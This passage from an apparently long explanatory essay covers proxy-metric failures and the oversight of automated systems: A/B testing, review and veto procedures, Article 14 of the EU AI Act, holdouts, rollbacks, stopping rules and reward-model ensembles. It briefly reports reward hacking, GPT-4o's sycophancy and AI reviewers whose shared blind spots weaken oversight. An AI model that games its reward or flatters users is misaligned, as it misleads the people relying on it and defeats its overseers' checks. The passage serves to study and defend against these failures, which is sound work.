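Dooskin also gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the prediction task on 330 tests and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The model scored 0.14 overall and 0.11 on tests with a statistically significant winner. The second score was not statistically distinguishable from chance. A larger Gemini model did no better.

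Asking a model for more votes added little, since 16 votes from one model were equivalent to about two independent ones. Panels from the two models agreed with each other (kappa 0.74) much more than with the real results (kappa about 0.2). Agreement between AI reviewers can therefore look like strong evidence when it mostly reflects similar training.

Raw accuracy can also mislead. In one set of new cases, the model gave 33 unanimous verdicts, and 25 of them (76%) were right. But the changed page had won 31 of those 33 tests, so always choosing it would have scored 94%.

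A later result is far more favourable. *Squoosh Bench* (2026), apparently from the same company, reports that a model called UX-1 correctly classified 84% of 318 past tests as a win for the original, a win for the change or inconclusive. Always guessing the most common result would have been right 43% of the time. This could be a real advance, but it is a vendor's claim about past tests. Predictions published before new tests begin would be much better evidence.

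None of these experiments asked a model to question an objective. The AI manager in Anthropic's shop had many of the same blind spots as the agent it supervised, which is a reason not to treat an AI reviewer's approval as independent. AI models may be more useful for suggesting specific problems that people can check. In one small trial, Squoosh's software listed 13 faults in web pages, and a second automated check, which had to locate each fault in the screenshot, confirmed 12.

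### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Green also objects that human oversight can make people comfortable with a system they should reject. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can escape the rule by adding a person who approves everything. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of them defines it precisely.

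Human oversight also shifts blame to the reviewers. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators, who had made a serious mistake but had not chosen the system. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, and to include evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green does not test this proposal. Its advantage is that the people accountable for the system can also change its objective.

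### Before the test: aims, failures and evidence

A company can apply the same principle to its own objectives. The review below has five steps, three of which come before anyone sees results. Parts of it have some support, but the sequence as a whole is a proposal.

Suppose a company wants to choose between versions of a customer service chatbot by the share of conversations that end without a transfer to staff. Reviewers first state the true aim, which is solving customers' problems, and the assumptions that connect it to the metric. The main assumption here is that a conversation without a transfer solved the problem. The list of omissions described earlier shows what else the metric leaves out.

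*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives an example of the causal failure described earlier. If a teacher awards marks for asking questions because students who ask them learn more, some students will ask questions that disrupt the lesson. Manheim also recommends settling conflicts between goals before choosing a metric. If the finance department wants a cheaper service and the support staff want fewer repeat calls, the chatbot's metric will implicitly favour one of these goals.

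This step rests on reasoning and past cases, not trials. The step becomes a formality when a team writes down the metric as the aim, for example "to resolve more conversations automatically". A simple check is to ask the team for a plausible story in which the metric rises but the aim suffers. If the team cannot give one, it has probably not separated the metric from the aim.

Next, the reviewers imagine that the launch has failed. The chair tells them that a year has passed and the metric went up, but the company has withdrawn the chatbot. Before any discussion, each person writes down why it failed. They might write that customers gave up and phoned instead, that the chatbot promised refunds it could not give, or that a designer hid the transfer button.

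The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the term *pre-mortem* for this exercise. Manheim recommends a version called "pre-gaming", in which people imagine how someone could exploit a metric. He considers it very helpful if done well, but warns that people often do it badly. Listing many imagined causes does not make any of them likely, so they are best treated as hypotheses to test.

A pre-mortem loses its value if it happens after the decision, or if people offer only vague causes such as "poor communication". Each explanation should show how the metric could have risen despite the failure, and somebody should be responsible for checking it. Manheim also warns against making a rule for every danger. A school that dictates how many hours teachers spend on each activity leaves them no room to do what helps their students most.

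Reviewers then name the evidence that would change the decision. For the chatbot, the company could phone 400 randomly chosen customers whose conversations ended without a transfer, and cancel the launch if more than 10% still had their problem.

Dooskin's own research shows why the limit should come first. When the AI model's votes were unanimous, its kappa was about 0.35 in the early data, which looked promising, but −0.10 on new cases. Under the rules Squoosh had fixed in advance, it could not claim success, and 33 verdicts were too few for it to declare failure.

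A limit is useful only if the sample is large enough to reliably show when it has been exceeded. If 15% of the chatbot's customers still have their problem, a sample of 400 has a better than 99% chance of exceeding the 10% limit, while a sample of 20 would miss the fault about 40% of the time. Teams can also undermine the check by raising the limit after seeing the results, so someone outside the team should keep a record of the original limit.

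### Before the launch: high scores and dissent

Once results are available, reviewers inspect the highest-scoring cases, where large errors tend to be concentrated. For the chatbot, these might be the types of request it almost never transfers. Reviewers would read those conversations and contact the customers.

The same applies to an experiment with a spectacular result. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) invoke Twyman's law, that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. Their example is a published test in which a new web page appeared to raise the rate of purchases or other desired actions by 337%. The old page had 3 successes from 82 visitors and the new one had 12 from 75, a statistically significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.01).

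To estimate how often such a result is false, let $s$ be the share of ideas that really work and $w$ the test's *power*, its chance of detecting one that does. At the usual 5% threshold, a change with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking like a significant improvement. The share of significant improvements that are false is then

$$\frac{0.025(1-s)}{0.025(1-s)+ws}.$$

If 33% of ideas work and the test has 80% power, about 6% of apparent improvements are false. But Kohavi and colleagues put the test's power at about 3%, which raises the share to 63%. If only 10% of ideas work, as in some search engines, 22% of apparent improvements are false even with 80% power.

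Large companies do act on this. Kohavi and colleagues report that they usually rerun surprising experiments with tens of millions of users.

Inspection becomes a formality when the team that built the system chooses the examples. Reviewers should draw the examples from the full ranking and judge each one before they see its score. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice better if they had to make their own preliminary decision first.

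For the same reason, reviewers should record dissent before they learn what their colleagues think. Each person writes whether they would launch, how likely they think serious harm is, and what would change their mind. They can revise their answers after seeing the results, but the originals stay on record. At OpenAI, such a record could have shown the staff's worries about sycophancy to whoever approved the launch.

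The evidence for this step is indirect. Dooskin's practitioners shared so many assumptions that the number who agreed meant very little, and discussion beforehand would probably make it mean even less. Recording dissent becomes a formality if the chair asks "any concerns?" at the end of a meeting, or if nobody compares the objections with what happened later.

### Who takes part, and who can block a launch

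The bird experiment suggests choosing reviewers who have information that the system lacks. The chatbot's review group should include support staff who hear from angry customers, an analyst who knows how the metric works and an engineer who knows how the chatbot could raise the metric. At least one member should gain nothing from the launch. The group needs to meet before the company trains the system, because changing the objective afterwards means discarding work. Manheim advises matching the effort to the importance of the metric and the likelihood of manipulation, so a minor change to a page may need only a short written check.

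Reviewers also need the power to stop something. Zillow reportedly restricted its pricing experts' ability to question its algorithm just as it was buying more homes. But giving everyone a veto has costs too. Take the invented reviewers from the discussion of GPT-4o, each of whom flags 60% of harmful launches and 10% of sound ones. As before, 5% of launches are harmful and a harmful launch costs ten times as much as a needless delay. If five such reviewers make independent errors, the results per 1,000 launches are:

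| The company holds a launch if | Harmful launches held | Sound launches held | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only reviewer objects | 60% | 10% | 295 |
| Any of five reviewers objects | 99% | 41% | 394 |
| At least two of five object | 91% | 8% | 121 |
| At least three of five object | 68% | 1% | 167 |
| All five object | 8% | almost none | 461 |

Letting any one reviewer veto a launch is worse than relying on a single reviewer because it holds up so many sound launches. Waiting for unanimous objections is worse still. Requiring two objections to stop a launch works best with these numbers, but the advantage depends on reviewers thinking differently. If all five always agreed, every rule would cost 295. With the correlation that Dooskin measured, five reviewers would be equivalent to only about 1.6 independent ones.

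A reasonable arrangement is for one objection to trigger a quick investigation, and for two objections from people in different jobs to pause the launch. A senior manager outside the team could overrule the objections, but would have to give written reasons and answer for the outcome. This keeps responsibility with someone who has the power to change the objective.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

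The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many that employers use for hiring and banks use to judge creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

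- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

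These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

Naming automation bias in the law meets part of Green's criticism, but making overseers aware of the bias is not enough to remove it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out more demanding conditions. Overseers should know that they may override the system, train on cases where it is wrong, and have information about its confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding the system should also not damage their careers, as it might if their employer judges them by how many cases they process.

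Article 14 mainly covers a system in use. A hospital could give its doctors every power on the list and still select patients by predicted cost. Article 9, which requires providers to identify and manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, comes closer to a review of the objective. Search rankings, social media feeds and offers on houses probably fall outside the high-risk categories, so any such review by their owners would be voluntary.

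## Limiting, monitoring and withdrawing an automated decision

Even a good review before launch will miss some faults, so the people responsible also need ways to limit the damage. Suppose a video service with 10 million subscribers wants to replace the system that recommends films. The new system raises viewing time in short tests, but the service wants people to be glad they subscribed, and it will not know for months whether more of them cancel. The service can restrict the new system before release, monitor it during release and go back to the old one if necessary.

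### Limits on how far the system may move

The service could let the new system change at most three of the ten films on each subscriber's home page. This protects against extremal failure, because most of the page still resembles pages that the service has seen people use.

A limit on distance from the old system does not correct errors in the score. If the video service's score overrates violent films, the three free places will go to violent films. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about the KL penalties that developers use to keep a language model near its starting point. Small changes can also add up, so the service has to compare each page with the old system's page, not the previous day's. Kwa and colleagues proved that a limit on average distance can miss rare, enormous errors.

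The limit blocks good changes along with bad ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured this effect for a language model trained by reinforcement learning. With a single reward model, they needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and the model's final performance suffered significantly. Scoring answers cautiously with five reward models gave a better score, so a looser limit, with a weight of 0.01, was enough and reduced performance by almost nothing.

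### Guardrails during the test

According to Schultzberg, teams at Spotify review a whole scorecard before a launch, checking that the success metrics improved and that the guardrails stayed within acceptable bounds. Guardrails catch only harms that someone thought to measure and that appear during the test, so they miss slow harms.

A test can also miss a harm it measures if it includes too few people. Suppose 60% of subscribers watch something in a given week, and the service will not accept a fall of more than 0.5 percentage points. It tests the new system on 40,000 people, compares them with another 40,000 and finds no difference. The 95% margin of error is about 0.7 points either way, so finding no significant fall does not rule out a fall of more than 0.5 points. To have an 80% chance of ruling that out for a harmless change, the service would need about 150,000 people in each group.

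More guardrails bring more false alarms. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 2.5% chance of wrongly signalling harm, a harmless change has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one. Losses too small to set off a guardrail can also add up. If 20 launches in a year each lower weekly viewing by 0.1 points, all of them may pass, and weekly viewing falls by 2 points over the year.

### Gradual release

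The service can then release the new system to 1% of subscribers, and later to 10% and 50%. Suppose the system has a fault that shows violent films on a child's profile in one of every 10,000 households. The fault would affect about ten households at the 1% stage, compared with 1,000 after a full release. If parents complain and somebody reads the complaints, the service can fix the fault early.

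Gradual release would probably miss a fault that affects one household in a million, because a stage with 100,000 households has only about a 10% chance of including an affected household. It also misses effects that depend on scale. For example, film studios have little reason to tailor trailers to a system that serves 1% of the audience, but a strong reason once it serves everyone.

The people in an early stage may also be unusual. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments tend to include too many highly active users and can miss people who do not visit during the test. Someone who opens the service once a month may react differently to a new home page. Each stage must therefore last long enough to include occasional users, which delays the benefits of a good change and means running two systems side by side.

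### The size of a holdout

Once most subscribers have the new system, the service can keep a random 10% on the old one to look for slow effects. Suppose 60% of new subscribers on the old system are still paying after six months, and the service wants to detect a fall to 59.7%. Let $p$ be the retention rate, $\delta$ the change to detect and $f$ the share of users in the holdout. The total number of users needed is approximately

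$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2 f(1-f)}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With $p = 0.6$, $\delta = 0.003$ and $f = 0.1$, the service needs about 232,000 people in the holdout and 2.3 million in total.

| Share held out | People in the holdout | Total users needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 211,000 | 21.1 million |
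| 5% | 220,000 | 4.4 million |
| 10% | 232,000 | 2.3 million |
| 50% | 418,000 | 0.84 million |

The holdout needs at least 209,000 people no matter how many others use the service, because enlarging the other group does not reduce the noise in the holdout. Detecting a fall half as large would quadruple every number in the table.

If the new system lowers retention by 0.3 points, about 6,300 extra subscribers among the 2.1 million who have it will leave before the service finds out. If it raises retention by the same amount, about 700 subscribers in the holdout will leave who would have stayed with the new system. Engineers also have to maintain the old system, which Sigerson and colleagues count among the main drawbacks of long experiments.

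A holdout gives the fairest comparison for slow effects, but it can be hard to interpret. Engineers make changes along the way, and a learning algorithm also changes on its own as it gathers data. The two groups may also influence each other. If the service trains the old system on viewing data from everyone, the new system's effect on what people watch will gradually shape the old system's recommendations to the holdout and hide the difference between the groups.

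### What a smaller firm can do

A firm with 100,000 users cannot detect a fall of 0.3 points. With a 10% holdout, it has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 1.4 points. Splitting users evenly gives it the same chance of detecting a fall of about 0.9 points, so an even split is the better design if the firm is willing to keep half of its users on the old version.

The firm can also use one holdout for many changes. If it makes ten changes in a year and each lowers retention by 0.2 points, it could not detect the effect of any single change. With a 10% holdout that receives none of the changes, it would very probably detect the combined fall of 2 points, but it would not know which changes caused it.

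The company may also be able to reduce the noise in its test. If users' behaviour before the test has a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome, adjusting for that behaviour roughly halves the number of users needed. The company can also interview 100 customers who cancelled. This may reveal that many of them could no longer find anything to watch, although it will not produce an estimate of the effect on retention.

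A small firm still can't measure the effect of a change as precisely as a large one. If its result is "no change, give or take a point" and losing a point would be unacceptable, it has a reason to keep the old version or make a smaller change.

### Stopping rules set in advance

A stopping rule specifies what the service will measure, when it will check, which result will make it stop using the new system, and who will turn the system off. Without a rule, a team that has spent months on the system can keep finding reasons to delay.

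The dates matter because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a change has no effect and the service tests it at the 5% level at five evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. With 20 checks it is about 25%. A simple correction for five checks is to require significance at the 1% level each time, but this makes real harm harder to detect early. For a serious harm, the service may prefer to accept the false alarms, just as it can be right to delay a launch over a reviewer's doubtful objection.

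The video service might set three rules. It would pause the release on the day of any confirmed case of violent films on a child's profile. It would go back to the old system if weekly viewing were clearly down by more than 0.5 points after a month. It would decide on retention after six months, using the holdout.

Such rules only cover failures that someone foresaw, so staff also need the authority to stop the system for other reasons. An organisation may also fail to follow its own rules. Neth notes that it may have legal or institutional reasons to keep optimising even when the proxies are failing, for example if a manager's bonus depends on them.

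### A tested return to the old version

A rollback limits the harm from a detected fault even if nobody understands its cause. The total delay is the time it takes to notice the problem, decide to act and make the switch. If approval takes three days, a service that can switch in ten minutes will still run the faulty system for more than three days after someone notices the problem.

An untested rollback may not work. The old system may depend on a database that engineers have since reorganised, or on servers that the company now uses for something else. The video service should practise the rollback before the launch by moving some subscribers to the new system and back, and timing how long it takes. A holdout helps because it keeps the old system running every day, but the company still has to check that a system serving 10% of subscribers can take on the rest.

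Going back to an earlier version does not remove faults that both versions share, as OpenAI found when it withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Some of the new system's mistakes will also remain if the service has retrained the old system on what people watched under the new one. To avoid this, the service has to save the old model together with the data and settings from before the launch, and pay to store and maintain them.

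After a rollback, the company still has the objective that caused the trouble. Researchers have studied three ways to make an imperfect objective safer to optimise, and each depends on information the company may not have.

### Changing the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that people can step in at regular intervals. Each time, these people see what the system has done so far and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

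This is not enough by itself, because a system might destroy a great deal of content diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone can react. The only choice that is safe in the worst case is therefore to switch it off immediately. To rule out this case, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it takes resources from one attribute only when it spends them on another. They prove that if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small increases in the proxy also increase true utility, because the system is moving resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more.

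In the earlier recommender example, suppose that revenue and engagement quality have each reached 6, while diversity and well-being have each fallen to 3.7. Utility is about 19.5. It is now more sensitive to diversity and well-being, so the designers should make their sum the new proxy. Optimising it raises utility to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. If the designers keep the new proxy after that, the original mistake recurs in reverse, and the system drives revenue and engagement quality to zero.

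The designers also have to review the system often enough. If it raises diversity and well-being by half a unit between reviews, they can stop it very close to the best state. If it raises them by three units, utility will be about 17.7 at the first review, lower than before they changed the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee therefore depends on a limit on how fast the system can change the world between reviews.

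Neth objects that the method needs measurements that people do not have. To choose the next proxy, the designers must measure the sensitivity of every attribute, meaning how much it contributes to true utility. In the example, they left out community well-being because it was extremely hard to measure, but the method now requires them to optimise it.

Neth still accepts that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent failure. If interviews suggest that subscribers are tired of seeing the same kind of film, the video service can add a measure of variety to its objective without knowing exactly how much variety is worth.

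### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop optimising a proxy reward, before true performance can fall. They describe a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. The proxy and the true reward are both linear functions of these frequencies, so each has one direction of change in which it rises fastest. The designers do not know the true reward, but they assume that the angle between the two directions is at most $\theta$.

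At first the system can move straight in the proxy's best direction. Eventually it reaches a boundary, for example because it has stopped taking some action altogether and cannot take it less often than never. It then has to turn. If it now moves at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's best direction, the proxy rises at only $\cos\varphi$ times its fastest rate. The true reward's best direction could be a further $\theta$ away, so the true reward might be falling once $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees. This happens when

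$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta.$$

The system therefore stops when the gain in the proxy per unit of change in behaviour drops below $\sin\theta$ times its fastest rate. This threshold is half the fastest rate when $\theta$ is 30 degrees and about 17% of it when $\theta$ is 10 degrees, so a smaller angle lets the system continue for longer.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it. But the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward might fall, and the actual one is often still rising. On average, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. That is a large loss to accept unless a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

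The guarantee also depends on the designers' estimate of $\theta$. If the true angle is larger, the result can be as bad as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the way the designers learned the proxy. A company will seldom have a reliable estimate, but it can still check whether each further gain in viewing time requires a bigger change to what people see. If it does, the case for continuing gets weaker.

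Neth considers a simpler version in which people stop when they notice that things are getting worse, build a better proxy and start again. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not an angle. Neth points out that this is often hard to know, especially if the harm arrives late. Even a visible decline may have another cause, such as a natural disaster or an adversary's actions.

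A holdout group, which doesn't get the new system, helps separate the system's effects from other causes. If a recession makes people cancel their subscriptions, it should affect both groups, so the difference between them still shows the effect of the new system. A holdout cannot reveal a delayed harm before it occurs, or a harm that the service does not measure.

### Requiring several proxies to agree

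Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points, then combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The invented scores below show why this helps and when it stops helping. The penalty is half the variance.

| Answer | True value | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
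| Sound | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad, and one model overrates it | 2 | 9, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Bad, and all five overrate it | 1 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If only the first two answers are available, choosing by the mean gives the bad one, while both cautious rules give the sound one. If the third answer is also available, every rule gives the third.

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, as in Gao and colleagues' work, a 7-billion-parameter model stood in for human judgement, and in some runs a quarter of the training labels were wrong. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, averaging the scores led to overoptimisation if the labels were noisy, but neither cautious rule did. Combining the scores improved final performance over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules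 reduced overoptimisation, but prevented it only when used with the small KL penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues worked with real human preferences and were less optimistic. They trained five language models from scratch and made five reward models from each. The reward models did about equally well on ordinary tests, but two with different initial training disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Coste and colleagues had combined reward models that shared their initial training, but combining models with different initial training worked better.

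Some faults survived every combination of reward models. All the reward models shared these faults, so disagreement between them could not expose the problem. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants trained to be helpful overused stock formats.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that this limit is general. If every model overrates an answer by 7 points, their scores are the same as they would be if the answer were 7 points better. Without further assumptions, only an outside measure can distinguish the two cases. That measure will also have errors, and if there is only one, its noise can't be distinguished from an error that all the models share. The paper shows that comparing the models with two outside measures separates the two kinds of error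 if the measures' errors are independent, for example if one is an exact check and the other a separate judge.

Models from different companies are less independent than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

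All nine judges on the panel, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been wrong. Newer models may do better, but using nine judges clearly does not guarantee nine independent judgments.

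Schultzberg recommends using several different product metrics as proxies, since a team is then less likely to raise one without harming another. Yet the Bing bug raised both queries and revenue, because each rose when people could not find what they wanted. Neth objects that a whole set of proxies can leave out something that nobody can measure. Before relying on agreement among its metrics, a company should ask whether one plausible failure could raise them all. If it could, interviewing one unhappy customer may be more useful than adding another metric.

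### Harms that a rollback cannot undo

The video service can restore its old home page in minutes, but it can't bring back a subscriber who has joined a competitor or make a child forget a frightening scene. Other automated decisions do permanent harm more often. A company can't recall leaked private data, a hospital can't make up for care it failed to give a patient who has since died, and Zillow couldn't return thousands of houses to their sellers.

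Such harms are worse when results are slow to appear. If a system makes $r$ decisions a day and a bad result takes $t$ days to appear, the system will have made about $rt$ decisions before anyone sees how the first one turned out. A company that bought homes as fast as Zillow did in the third quarter of 2021, and resold each one after six months, would own more than 19,000 homes before its first resale.

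A cap on unresolved decisions can limit losses that a rollback can't undo. Suppose a home-buying company can survive a loss of \$10 million, and in a bad market it might lose \$30,000 on each home. It should then own no more than 333 unsold homes, however large a profit its model predicts on the next one. The cap slows growth in good years, and it fails if the company underestimates its worst-case loss per home. If each home lost \$60,000, the company would lose about \$20 million.

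### When a decision should not be automated

For some decisions, a company has no safe way to learn whether an automated system works. If a serious failure does a million times as much harm as a correct decision does good, the company would need about three million decisions without a failure before it could be 95% confident that the benefits outweighed the harm. If the harm is also permanent, collecting that evidence would risk people's lives or livelihoods. The company could instead run the system without acting on its decisions and compare them with those of the people who now decide, but this only helps if someone can later tell which decision was right.

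The case against automation is strongest when a failure would be severe and irreversible and nobody would find out in time to prevent the next one. It is also strong when the objective leaves out something essential that the organisation cannot measure, or when the people responsible cannot name any result that would make them withdraw the system, since monitoring would then have no purpose.

People also make mistakes and may work to a bad target, so leaving a decision to them does not make it safe. If staff already decide by a crude rule and keep no records, a limited automated system with a holdout could be an improvement. A fair evaluation compares the system's errors with those of the process it would replace, if anyone has measured them.

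An organisation can often limit automation to the part of a decision where mistakes do little harm. A benefits office might let a system approve straightforward claims but send every possible refusal to a trained official. A wrong approval costs the office money it may recover, but a wrong refusal could leave a family unable to pay its rent, and the office might never hear from them again. The office should still check a random sample of the approvals, and the official needs enough time and authority to disagree with the system.
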